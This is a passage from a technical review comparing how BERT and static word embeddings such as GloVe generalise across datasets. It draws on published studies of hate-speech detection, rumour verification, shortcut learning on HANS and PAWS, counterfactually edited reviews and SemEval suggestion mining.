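The model trained on OLID scores 14 points higher on Founta than on OLID itself, and only 2 points below a model trained on Founta. Both datasets have broad labels for offensive or abusive language, and their creators used similar search terms. The model trained on Waseem generalises much worse. Waseem's creators labelled 1,972 tweets as racist, but Twitter had removed so many that Swamy and colleagues could download only 17 of them. The model therefore learned almost only about sexism, and it missed much of what is labelled as abuse in the other datasets.

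Other work also suggests that broad labels transfer better than narrow ones. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), a classifier trained on toxic Wikipedia comments flagged 94% of the abusive tweets in Founta's dataset, but the Wikipedia data worked poorly for detecting sexist or racist tweets. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021), in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models*, found that "toxic", "abusive" and "offensive" were better categories to train on than "hate speech".

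A model trained on one dataset can score poorly on another about the same subject. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) trained BERTweet, a BERT-type model pretrained on tweets, on a dataset about sexism. It scored 87 on that dataset but 52 on another about sexism, on a scale where guessing gives at most 50. Unlike the other two studies, they also counted only the hateful tweets in Founta as positive. Founta scores can therefore come from different tasks, so comparing scores from separate papers gives little evidence about which embedding is better.

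Some labels are also systematically wrong. According to Swamy and colleagues, annotators of the Davidson dataset labelled 2,161 tweets in African American English as offensive or hateful because they contained the n-word, although the writers used it informally among themselves. A contextual model could in principle distinguish this use from a slur, but training on these labels teaches it to classify both the same way. A closer fit to the source dataset would then lower the model's score on a target dataset with more careful labels.

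### Whether BERT's scores fall less than those of older models

Yin and Zubiaga conclude from their review that BERT also loses performance across datasets, though slightly less than older models. They put the losses at about 30 points of macro-F1 or more for LSTM-based and similar models, and at 2 to 30 points for the BERT model of Swamy and colleagues. The range for BERT does not match the table above, where changes from source to target run from a 14-point gain to a 35-point loss.

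The datasets explain much of the apparent difference between the models. Arango, Pérez and Poblete took two of the older models that the review discusses, trained them on Waseem and tested them on tweets about women and immigrants. Both lost about 30 points. BERT trained on Waseem has a similar drop of 28 to 35 points. However, the test datasets differ, and errors in the original evaluations had inflated the older models' in-distribution scores, which would also inflate their drops.

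A fair comparison has to test both kinds of model on the same pairs of datasets. Swamy and colleagues also trained an LSTM on frozen Twitter GloVe vectors, but they used only BERT for the cross-dataset tests. In-distribution, BERT led the GloVe model by 2 to 5 points of macro-F1. Contextual embeddings do not always score higher than GloVe even in-distribution, since ELMo scored below the GloVe model on three of the four datasets.

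Fortuna and colleagues tested both contextual and static models across nine datasets with standardised labels. They trained BERT, ALBERT, fastText (the static model) and a support vector machine, and analysed 1,698 classifiers in total. Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and Finetuning*, summarise the results as showing that transformers generalised better in most cases. Fortuna and colleagues found that a classifier had to do well in-distribution to generalise well, and that the categories and the share of unfamiliar vocabulary in the target dataset mattered as much. This supports starting with BERT rather than fastText, although fastText may still do better on some dataset pairs.

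Antypas and Camacho-Collados tested no static embedding, but they compared a transformer, BERTweet, with a conventional classifier, a support vector machine. They trained both on the same 5,291 tweets from a dataset called MHS and tested them on MHS and eleven other Twitter datasets. BERTweet led by 9.3 points on MHS. It also led on all eleven other datasets, by 2 to 19 points and by 8.7 on average. The support vector machine scored below 50 on seven of the eleven, and BERTweet on two. BERTweet's lead was thus about as large on new data as in-distribution, whereas on film reviews BERT's lead over GloVe grew from 0.8 to 7.6 points.

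The same study also tested RoBERTa against TimeLMs-21, which is RoBERTa with further pretraining on tweets. When both models were trained on the same small dataset of racist and sexist tweets, TimeLMs-21 did better on seven of eleven other datasets and RoBERTa on four. The average difference was only about one point. If tweets help GloVe equally little, training GloVe on Twitter text gave it only a small advantage in the tests by Malik and colleagues. Tweets could matter more for GloVe, though, because it has no vectors for words outside its vocabulary.

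A more varied training set helped much more. When Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained BERTweet on a balanced sample from all their datasets, equal in size to the best single training set, its average score rose from 58.3 to 68.6. This comparison favours the mixture, because the mixture contains tweets from the same sources as the test sets. They also labelled a new test set of tweets from 2022, on which the mixture raised the scores of all five models by 8 to 25 points. That set has only 20 hateful tweets, so one tweet changes recall by 5 points and the size of the gain is very uncertain. Still, someone with an unsatisfactory GloVe classifier may gain as much from adding a second labelled dataset as from switching to BERT.

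### Near-perfect scores from language models

Nasir and colleagues report that the problem nearly disappears with large language models. They ran posts through LLaMA-7B or Vicuna-7B, models from 2023 that are weak by current standards, and trained a small classifier on the final layer's vectors. For each of nine datasets, the best classifier trained on a different dataset reached an F1 between 0.95 and 1.

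These scores are too high to believe. A classifier trained on posts from the social network Gab supposedly reached 0.998 on one of the nine, Founta's collection with only the hateful and normal tweets. Antypas and Camacho-Collados got only 57 to 62 out of 100 on their own sample of hateful and normal tweets from the same collection, even with transformers trained on all their datasets combined. Annotators disagree so often about hate speech that near-perfect agreement with the labels would be surprising in any case.

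Nasir and colleagues acknowledge that their training and test data may have overlapped, that the language models may have seen the datasets during pretraining, and that they could not reproduce their results three months later. Their fine-tuned models had also seen 1,000 labelled examples from each of the nine datasets, so no target dataset was new to those models. Larger and newer models may well generalise better than BERT, but this experiment is not usable evidence that they do.

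### Rumours: a lead for word2vec at the level of guessing

Some of the largest leads for a static embedding come from rumour verification, which means deciding whether a rumour on social media is true. Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues (2022) compared BERT with an LSTM on word2vec vectors in *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models*. They used PHEME, which has 6,425 Twitter conversations about nine news events, and two smaller collections, Twitter15 and Twitter16. The four labels are true, false, unverified and non-rumour, so guessing gives a macro-F1 of at most 0.25.

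| Source → target | word2vec with LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 → Twitter15 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| PHEME → PHEME | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| PHEME → Twitter15 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| PHEME → Twitter16 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Twitter15 → PHEME | 0.24 | 0.16 |

When Kochkina and colleagues trained the models on Twitter15, BERT led word2vec by 27 points on Twitter15 but trailed it by 9 on PHEME. Anyone who chose between them by their Twitter15 scores would therefore pick the one that scored lower on PHEME. But word2vec's 0.24 on PHEME is no better than guessing, so its lead there does not show that it learned anything about rumours that applies to other datasets. When they trained the models on PHEME instead, BERT stayed ahead on both targets.

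The in-distribution scores on Twitter15 were probably too high. Its standard split is random, so conversations about the same rumour can appear in both the training and the test data. For PHEME, Kochkina and colleagues held out one news event at a time. BERT scored only 0.34 on this test, but its score barely fell when they tested the PHEME-trained model on Twitter15. The harder in-distribution test therefore predicted performance on new data much better.

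Kochkina and colleagues collected 775 conversations about Covid-19 claims and used them to test models trained on six combinations of the older datasets. Word2vec again outperformed BERT, with a higher macro-F1 in all six cases. When trained on all three older datasets, it had an accuracy of 34%, compared with 3% for BERT.

The cause is mostly a mismatch of labels. The Covid-19 data contain only true and false rumours, but the models could also answer "unverified" or "non-rumour". The published precision and recall imply that BERT gave one of these two answers, neither of which could be correct, for more than nine in ten conversations. The word2vec model answered "true" or "false" about nine times in ten, but fewer than 40% of those answers were correct. Its advantage was therefore in choosing labels that occur in the target data, not in telling true rumours from false ones. Always answering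 "false" would have been correct 62% of the time, slightly more than the 60% BERT reached after Kochkina and colleagues added three labelled conversations per claim to the training data.

The two models also had different inputs. BERT received only the tweet that started each conversation, while the word2vec LSTM received the replies as well. Replies may help on a new topic, because people question doubtful claims in similar ways whatever the subject. An advantage from the replies would not be evidence about static embeddings. Kochkina and colleagues report a single run for each model, so we cannot tell from their results how much of any gap is due to the random seed.

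They suspect that new vocabulary causes much of the loss. To measure how much the vocabulary changes, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the frequencies of word $i$ in the target and source datasets. The sum is zero if the frequencies are identical and grows as they diverge. Across 13 combinations of training and test data, its correlation with the models' average accuracy was −0.76. But three of these are in-distribution tests, where the vocabulary is similar and accuracy is high for many other reasons too, and two include labelled examples from the target. Among the remaining eight, the correlation is only about −0.5, which is too few data points to separate the effect of new words from that of new topics and labels.

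## Tests of why classifiers fail on new data

Cross-dataset tests measure how far a score falls but rarely show why, because topic, labels and class frequency all change together. Other researchers have looked for causes more directly by editing texts, hiding words or removing chosen training examples.

BERT might plausibly do worse than GloVe on new data, because a fine-tuned BERT has far more weights to fit shortcuts with than a small network on frozen GloVe vectors, and fine-tuning can overwrite pretrained features that would have helped on the target dataset. But most shortcuts have exceptions in the training data, such as a positive review of a horror film when most horror reviews are negative, and a model with broad pretraining may need fewer exceptions to learn the real rule.

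### Word overlap as a shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces HANS, a test of whether models use shortcuts in natural language inference. In this task, a model should answer "entailment" if one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. One pair in HANS has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The hypothesis does not follow, but all its words appear in the premise, so a model that relies on word overlap will wrongly answer "entailment".

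The shortcut works well on MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 pairs. Among MNLI pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, McCoy and colleagues found that the shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 and the wrong answer for 261. HANS has 30,000 pairs built from templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer for exactly half of them.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads each sentence with LSTMs, and SPINN combines words according to the sentence's grammatical structure. All three normally take GloVe vectors as input. The fourth was a fine-tuned BERT-base. The HANS columns show averages across three kinds of overlap.

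| Model | MNLI | HANS pairs where the shortcut is right | HANS pairs where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 6% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 12% |

BERT scored highest on the pairs that contradict the shortcut, but its 12% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. It got none of the passive sentences like the one about the doctor right. Linguists scored 97% on a sample of HANS, so the sentences are not unreasonably hard. BERT clearly uses the shortcut, but there is no evidence in the HANS results that it does so more than the GloVe-based models.

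McCoy and colleagues then added HANS-like pairs to the training data, held back some of the 30 sentence types, and tested the models on the types they had not seen. Averaged over all 30, BERT classified 64% of these pairs correctly, ESIM 53%, SPINN 49% and DA 41%. Most of BERT's lead came from types that contradict the shortcut, on which it scored 56% and ESIM 35%. In one such type, "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" does not entail "The lawyer saw the banker". BERT classified 98% of these pairs correctly and ESIM none. On the passive types, every model scored zero. BERT therefore often applied what it had learned from one kind of counterexample to another, but not reliably.

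### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, examined where this advantage comes from. Besides MNLI and HANS, they used QQP, a dataset of question pairs that asks whether two questions mean the same, and PAWS, whose pairs share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. An example is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. These are the accuracies in percent:

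| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

BERT trained from random weights, without pretraining, did no better than guessing on HANS, even though it can also use context. BERT's advantage on HANS therefore depends on pretraining, and the ability to use context is not enough.

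MNLI contains 727 pairs, about 0.2% of the data, in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it. To test whether these pairs mattered, Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap. Once 6.4% of the training data was gone, most pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. So pretraining had made the models better at learning from rare exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut, but had not taught them to avoid it. Without exceptions, they did about as badly as models with no pretraining.

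On PAWS, the GloVe-based ESIM reversed the ranking and beat BERT-base by 2.8 points, but both scored below 50%, and the BERT without pretraining beat them both. QQP has only about 250 PAWS-like counterexamples, and the PAWS pattern is harder to learn than the HANS one. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 PAWS pairs, the models struggled to reach 90%, whereas the same number of HANS pairs quickly took them to 100%. Training BERT-base on related tasks alongside QQP raised its PAWS score from 36.1 to 45.9, but the score fell back to 38.2 when Tu and colleagues removed the counterexamples from QQP.

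Longer fine-tuning also raised BERT-base's score on HANS, which kept improving until about the tenth pass over the data, while its MNLI score stopped improving after about three. An earlier study that used the usual short training measured only 53.8% on HANS, although part of the difference may be chance, since HANS scores vary a lot between training runs. The improvement with longer training suggests that fitting the source dataset more closely doesn't always make a model rely more on that dataset's shortcuts.

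HANS and PAWS both require a model to compare two sentences whose word order decides the answer. Like sentence similarity, such tasks probably favour BERT more than ordinary text classification does.

### Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment

A classifier can use the word "horror" in film reviews as a shortcut, because it often occurs in negative reviews even though it describes the genre and not the reviewer's opinion. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 IMDb reviews without making unnecessary changes. A negative review of a horror film became a positive review of a horror film, so a classifier that relies on genre will fail on the edited reviews.

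Researchers trained five kinds of classifier on 1,707 original reviews and tested them on other original reviews and on edited versions. Naive Bayes and the support vector machine used word counts, and the LSTM learned its word vectors from scratch. None of the five used GloVe.

| Model | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 47.3% | 27.6 |
| Support vector machine | 80.0% | 51.0% | 29.0 |
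| LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% | 23.6 |
| ELMo with LSTM | 81.9% | 66.7% | 15.2 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 87.4% | 82.2% | 5.2 |

BERT had the most adjustable weights but the smallest drop. The simplest models failed completely on the edited reviews. Having many adjustable weights therefore does not by itself make a classifier rely more on shortcuts.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested classifiers on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. Those test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, so the table uses the balanced versions from a later study, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020). Each model was trained on about 3,400 reviews, either all originals or half originals and half versions rewritten by people or by a program. The later study tried four programs, and the table shows one of them.

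| Test data | Training reviews | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Originals | 74.3 | 74.5 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| Amazon | Half rewritten by people | 78.6 | 79.3 | 71.4 | 83.3 |
| Amazon | Half rewritten by a program | 73.0 | 74.3 | 63.8 | 71.3 |
| Tweets | Originals | 63.7 | 63.1 | 50.7 | 72.6 |
| Tweets | Half rewritten by people | 72.4 | 66.8 | 58.2 | 82.8 |
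| Tweets | Half rewritten by a program | 63.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 79.3 |
| Yelp | Originals | 82.3 | 81.9 | 72.0 | 84.3 |
| Yelp | Half rewritten by people | 86.3 | 85.6 | 73.7 | 86.6 |
| Yelp | Half rewritten by a program | 82.1 | 81.3 | 68.6 | 78.8 |

BERT had the highest accuracy on all three targets, both with original reviews and with human edits. Its lead on Yelp was only 2 points over naive Bayes with original reviews and 0.3 points with human edits. Human edits helped every model on every target, as expected if they provide counterexamples that the original reviews lack.

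By contrast, BERT scored 8.7 points lower on Amazon with the program's rewrites than with originals alone, while the support vector machine scored only 0.2 points lower. The pattern was similar on Yelp. Across the four programs and three targets, BERT scored lower than a word-count model in three of twelve cases. A likely explanation is that the programs left traces in the text that predicted the label, and BERT was better at finding them. This is the best support in these experiments for the idea that a more flexible model fits more shortcuts. But the same rewrites that lowered BERT's scores on Amazon and Yelp raised its accuracy on tweets by 6.7 points, so the harm was not consistent.

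The later study also gives a reason why a better embedding might reduce reliance on shortcuts. Suppose a review's label depends only on the opinion in it, while its genre merely tends to go along with that opinion. A linear model that measures the opinion exactly will give genre no weight. If it can only measure the opinion with some error, genre becomes useful as extra evidence. Suppose opinion and genre each have variance 2 and covariance 1, the label equals the opinion plus noise, and the measurement error has variance $s$. The formulas in the study then give these weights:

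$$w_{\text{opinion}} = \frac{3}{3+2s}, \qquad w_{\text{genre}} = \frac{s}{3+2s}$$

At $s=0$ the weights on opinion and genre are 1 and 0. At $s=3$ they are both 1/3, so the model relies on the two equally. An embedding that represents opinions poorly acts like a large $s$. If BERT represents "not exactly a masterpiece" better than GloVe does, a classifier built on it can rely less on genre. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that real text is much messier than this model.

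### Stop words and keywords

Classifiers can use even stop words, such as "and", "of" and "the", as shortcuts. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) deleted all other words from each text and shuffled the stop words. A BERT model trained and tested on these shuffled words correctly classified reviews as positive or negative 69% of the time on IMDb and 77% on Yelp, compared with 50% for guessing.

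A classifier might not use this information when it has the full text. Liusie and colleagues trained two versions of BERT on full IMDb reviews, one pretrained and one not, and tested both on IMDb reviews, Rotten Tomatoes reviews and tweets labelled by emotion.

| Model and test input | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full text | 94.2 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Without pretraining, full text | 88.2 | 73.7 | 59.1 |
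| BERT, stop words only | 57.7 | 53.7 | 50.0 |
| Without pretraining, stop words only | 60.0 | 57.3 | 50.5 |

With full text, BERT's lead over the network without pretraining grew from 6 points on IMDb to 12 on tweets, and BERT gained less from the stop words. On full tweets, the predictions of the network without pretraining still followed the stop-word pattern of IMDb, while BERT's followed it only mildly. Pretraining seems to have reduced reliance on this shortcut. But GloVe vectors are also pretrained, so the experiment cannot show whether BERT or GloVe protects better against it.

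Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, studied a more obvious shortcut, the keywords of a domain. A classifier that looks for news about the company Apple may learn to rely on the word "apple", and then misclassify a sentence about eating one. MASKER is a fine-tuning method that discourages this. It first fine-tunes BERT normally and picks out the ten words per class to which the model gives the most attention. It then fine-tunes again with two extra tasks. In one, the model must restore hidden keywords from the surrounding text. In the other, it must give every class the same probability when most of the words that are not keywords are missing.

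The next table gives accuracy when the training and test reviews came from different datasets. "Food" is a collection of food reviews, and DOC is an older neural classifier without a transformer.

| Source → target | DOC | BERT | BERT with MASKER |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → SST-2 | 77.9 | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| IMDb → Food | 78.3 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 76.9 | 85.7 | 88.4 |
| SST-2 → Food | 64.5 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
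| Food → IMDb | 67.3 | 77.3 | 85.6 |
| Food → SST-2 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 80.0 |

Ordinary BERT beat DOC on all six transfers, and in five of them its lead was larger than on the source dataset. But its accuracy still fell 29 points from Food to SST-2. MASKER recovered 12 of these points while accuracy on the food reviews stayed at 96.5%. The words that most influenced the predictions also changed, from ones like "moonlight" to ones like "astonishing".

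It is less certain that keywords were the problem. When Moon and colleagues chose the "keywords" at random, either exercise alone still gave about 79% for models trained on Food and tested on SST-2, almost as much as the full method. They also trained the MASKER models for about twice as many passes as ordinary BERT, and Tu and colleagues found that longer training can help by itself. Whatever the cause, the improvement came from a change in fine-tuning, because both used the same pretrained BERT.

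### Genres on new topics

A classifier can use topic as a shortcut when the label is meant to capture something else, such as genre. If most of the instructions in the training data are about software, the classifier may learn to recognise software instead. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023) tested this in *BERT Goes Off-Topic* with six genres, including news, instructions, encyclopedia articles and product reviews.

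Researchers used a topic model, which groups texts by the words they contain, to score every document on 25 topics. For a topic such as medicine, they fine-tuned BERT-large or RoBERTa-large on the documents in each genre that scored lowest for medicine and tested it on documents that scored highest. They then trained the same model on an equal number of documents about medicine and repeated the test. F1 was 20 to 30 points lower with the off-topic training data. Because both models were tested on the same documents, this is a target drop, and a harder test set cannot explain it.

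As a remedy, Roussinov and Sharoff trained a text generator to write documents in each genre on the missing topics. Adding these to the training data raised F1 by 2 to 6 points on average. For one topic it rose from 57.6 to 73.0, but for others it hardly rose. This fits Tu and colleagues' findings, since a generated product review about medicine is a counterexample to the link between genre and topic.

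Roussinov and Sharoff compared contextual models only with each other, so a 20-to-30-point drop is no reason to prefer GloVe. An average of GloVe vectors mostly reflects which words a text contains, and those words depend heavily on topic, so the performance of a classifier built on such averages might well drop even more.

### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, describe a way in which fine-tuning can do harm even if the source dataset contains no shortcut. They analyse a simple linear model,

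$$f(x) = v^{\top} B x$$

where $x$ is the input, the pretrained matrix $B$ turns it into features, and $v$ is the head, the new classifier on top. Training only the head leaves $B$ fixed. Fine-tuning changes both, usually from a random $v$, to reduce the squared error on the training inputs (the rows of $X$) and their correct outputs $Y$. The gradient, which determines how $B$ changes, is

$$\nabla_B = 2v\,(XB^{\top}v - Y)^{\top}X$$

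Let $u$ be a direction in which the training inputs do not vary, so that $Xu = 0$. Then $\nabla_B u = 0$, and fine-tuning never changes the features for $u$. It therefore changes only the features for inputs like the training data. The head adapts to these new features and no longer fits those that stayed the same.

A two-word example shows the effect. Let a review's score be $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where $x_1$ counts the word "gripping" and $x_2$ counts "durable". Both words are equally positive, and each should add 2 to the score. Pretraining has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The source dataset consists of film reviews, in which "gripping" occurs but "durable" never does.

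Training only the head gives $v = 2$, and both words correctly add 2. If fine-tuning instead changes everything, starting from $v = 0$, it raises $v$ and $b_1$ together until $vb_1 = 2$. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends at $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. "Gripping" correctly adds 2, but $b_2$ is still 1, so "durable" adds only 1.25. Both classifiers are perfect on film reviews, but the fine-tuned one underrates praise for kitchen appliances.

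The remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune the whole model. In the example, training the head brings $v$ to 2 and the error to zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. With real data some error remains, but the features move much less than they would if fine-tuning began with an untrained head.

Kumar and colleagues proved that in a linear model, fine-tuning does worse out of distribution (OOD) than training only the head if the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. Stopping early does not solve the problem. In their tests on ten image datasets, fine-tuning averaged 85% in-distribution and 59% OOD, while training only the head averaged 83% and 66%. Training the head first and then fine-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point in-distribution and 10 points OOD. Fine-tuning could do better OOD than training only the head when the pretrained features were worse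 or the in-distribution and OOD datasets were very similar.

BERT meets one of the conditions, because its classification head normally starts from random weights. But a 7-point loss on images is a poor estimate of the loss on text. In text classification, fine-tuning had mixed effects in Büyüköz's thesis and did not change BERT's best score in Hoy and Koulouri's test on Facebook pages. Frozen BERT features may not be good enough for many tasks, in which case changing them would do less harm.

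The problem can also affect tuned GloVe vectors, since words missing from the source dataset keep their old vectors, as "durable" does in the example. In BERT, all words pass through the same layers, so fine-tuning on film reviews also changes the vector for "durable", which may improve it or make it worse. The linear analysis therefore applies more directly to tuned GloVe vectors than to BERT.

### Context, pretraining and fine-tuning

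In these experiments, the harm that can be traced to a specific cause comes mostly from the training data or fine-tuning. MASKER, longer training on MNLI and training the head first all improved results without a different pretrained model. Feature distortion cannot occur in a frozen BERT, though a classifier on top of it can still learn shortcuts.

Comparisons of BERT with an untrained copy of itself show that pretraining reduces reliance on stop words, and also on word overlap if the training data contain some exceptions to the overlap pattern. BERT also has an advantage over GloVe-based models on HANS, but the models differ in their use of context, pretraining, size and fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences explains it.

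The comparison of ELMo with a plain LSTM on edited film reviews comes closest to testing context alone, though it is uneven because the LSTM had no pretrained vectors. With 1,707 training reviews, ELMo's drop was 8 points smaller than the LSTM's. With 3,400 original reviews, both dropped by about 21 points. A fairer test would put the same classifier on frozen GloVe and frozen BERT and use the edited reviews to see which relies more on genre. For now, someone whose fine-tuned BERT does badly on new data has better reason to add counterexamples or change the fine-tuning than to replace BERT with GloVe.

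## Repeated training runs of the same model

A classifier's score on new data also depends on its random seed, which sets the new classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Kochkina and colleagues ran each rumour classifier once, and Hendrycks and colleagues probably did the same with their Yelp classifiers. If a model's OOD score changes a lot between runs, BERT or GloVe can appear to generalise better by chance.

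### Ten runs on hotel reviews

One result from 2019 looks like strong evidence against BERT. It comes from a competition on finding suggestions in online text, such as "Be sure to specify a room at the back of the hotel". The organisers' paper, *SemEval-2019 Task 9* (Negi, Daudert and Buitelaar, 2019), describes two versions of the task, both with training sentences from suggestion forums for software. One version tested classifiers on other sentences from those forums, and the other on hotel reviews. The score was F1 for the suggestion class, out of 100.

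In *ThisIsCompetition at SemEval-2019 Task 9*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained five models ten times each and tested every run on the competition's trial set of 808 sentences about hotels, half of which were suggestions. Standard BERT used only the classification token. Two other versions passed BERT's vectors for all the words through an additional network.

| Model | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Mean | Standard deviation |
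|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 0.0 | 70.6 | 22.5 | 31.0 |
| BERT with a convolutional network | 0.0 | 74.6 | 28.2 | 34.1 |
| BERT with a recurrent network | 54.0 | 88.8 | 74.9 | 8.8 |
| GloVe-based network | 68.2 | 77.1 | 72.5 | 2.5 |
| Recurrent BERT and GloVe-based network combined | 69.3 | 89.2 | 82.4 | 5.6 |

An F1 of zero means the model correctly identified no suggestions. It most likely labelled every sentence "not a suggestion", the more common label in the training data. The mean and standard deviation imply that roughly six of standard BERT's ten runs scored at or near zero, while most of the others scored 60 to 70. Even those scores are poor, because a program that labels every sentence a suggestion would have an F1 of 66.7 on these data (50% precision and 100% recall). Standard BERT's best run was only 4 points above that, and the GloVe-based network's average only 6.

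With one run per model, the GloVe-based network could have beaten standard BERT by 77 points or lost to it by 2. Recurrent BERT's mean is 2.4 points higher than the GloVe-based network's, but the standard error of that difference is 2.9 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the GloVe-based network would beat recurrent BERT in about 40% of single-run comparisons. Comparing only each model's best run would give recurrent BERT a 12-point lead, because the best of ten runs tends to be higher when scores vary more.

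The experiment is weak evidence about how GloVe and BERT compare as embeddings. The GloVe-based network also used CoVe vectors, which are contextual and come from a translation model. BERT's vectors were clearly useful, since recurrent BERT did well and adding BERT to the GloVe-based network raised the mean by 10 points.

All five models also used domain-adversarial training, in which a second classifier learns to tell software sentences from hotel sentences and the main network learns to prevent this. The method needs unlabelled hotel sentences, so hotel text was not entirely new to any of the models. Without this training, the combined model's F1 on the trial set fell from 87.3 to 47.5.

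Park and colleagues did not publish software-forum scores for the ten runs. A run that labels every sentence "not a suggestion" would also score zero on the forums, and domain shift would not explain its failure. The runs may therefore have been unstable on any data, although the paper's title ends with "BERT is unstable for out-of-domain samples".

### Other classifiers on the same hotel reviews

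The official hotel test set had 824 sentences, 42% of them suggestions. Labelling every sentence in this set a suggestion gives an F1 of 59.4.

| Classifier | F1 on the hotel test set |
|---|---|
| Handwritten rules, the competition winner | 85.8 |
| Ensemble of BERT-large models | 85.8 |
| BERT-large with the standard classifier | 83.0 |
| Recurrent BERT and GloVe-based network combined | 79.6 |
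| Support vector machine on a count of keywords | 73.3 |
| Organisers' rules | 73.2 |
| Averaged BERT-base vectors, frozen | 70.5 |
| GloVe-based network of Park and colleagues | 64.9 |
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 56.4 |

Standard BERT can therefore do well on this task. Liu, Wang and Sun (2019), in *OleNet at SemEval-2019 Task 9*, fine-tuned BERT-large without domain-adversarial training and got an F1 of 83.0 with the standard classifier. However, they used the labelled hotel trial sentences to choose the settings and the threshold. F1 on hotel reviews peaked early in the first pass over the training data and then fell, while F1 on the software forums kept rising until the third pass, so someone without labelled hotel sentences would probably have trained for too long.

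The fairest comparison of the embeddings is in Prasanna and Seelan's *Zoho at SemEval-2019 Task 9* (2019). They averaged either GloVe vectors or frozen BERT-base vectors, put the same type of small network on top, and trained each version with five random seeds. On the trial sets, where half of the sentences in each domain are suggestions, BERT led by 5.9 points on software forums (82.6 to 76.7) and by 11.6 on hotel reviews (75.7 to 64.0). BERT's score was 7 points lower on hotel reviews than on software forums, while GloVe's was 13 points lower. On the hotel test set, BERT led by 14 points.

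BERT was at least as stable as GloVe in this experiment. Prasanna and Seelan give 95% confidence intervals of ±4.1 points for BERT and ±4.7 for GloVe on the hotel test set. With five runs, such an interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the standard deviations were about 3.3 and 3.8 points.

How rare labels were handled mattered even more than the embedding. Only about a quarter of the training sentences were suggestions, so Prasanna and Seelan duplicated them until the classes were equal. Without the duplicates, the F1 of averaged BERT vectors on the hotel test set fell from 70.5 to 45.6. Precision rose from 79% to 88%, but recall fell from 64% to 31%, which means the classifier was labelling too few sentences as suggestions.

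*INRIA at SemEval-2019 Task 9* (Markov and Villemonte De la Clergerie, 2019) describes a keyword-based classifier that scored an F1 of 51.2 on the software test set, ranking 28th of 33 teams, and 73.3 when transferred to hotel reviews, ranking ninth of 16. Most of the rise in F1 comes from class frequency, because only 10% of the software test sentences were suggestions. On that set, the classifier found 75% of the suggestions and wrongly flagged 14% of the other sentences. At the hotel test set's class frequency, the same error rates would give an F1 of 77, slightly above the actual 73.3. The keywords were also chosen partly from the labelled hotel trial data, so the hotel test was not fully out of distribution.

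The winning rules had a similar advantage because Potamias, Neofytou and Siolas (2019), in *NTUA-ISLab at SemEval-2019 Task 9*, took some of their word patterns from the same collection of hotel reviews that supplied the test sentences. Their result shows that knowing the target domain helps, not that simple features generalise better than BERT.

### A hundred runs with the same benchmark score

BERT's out-of-distribution scores can vary widely between runs even when no run fails on the source dataset. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the seed. They tested all 100 models on HANS, whose sentence pairs show whether a model relies on word overlap.

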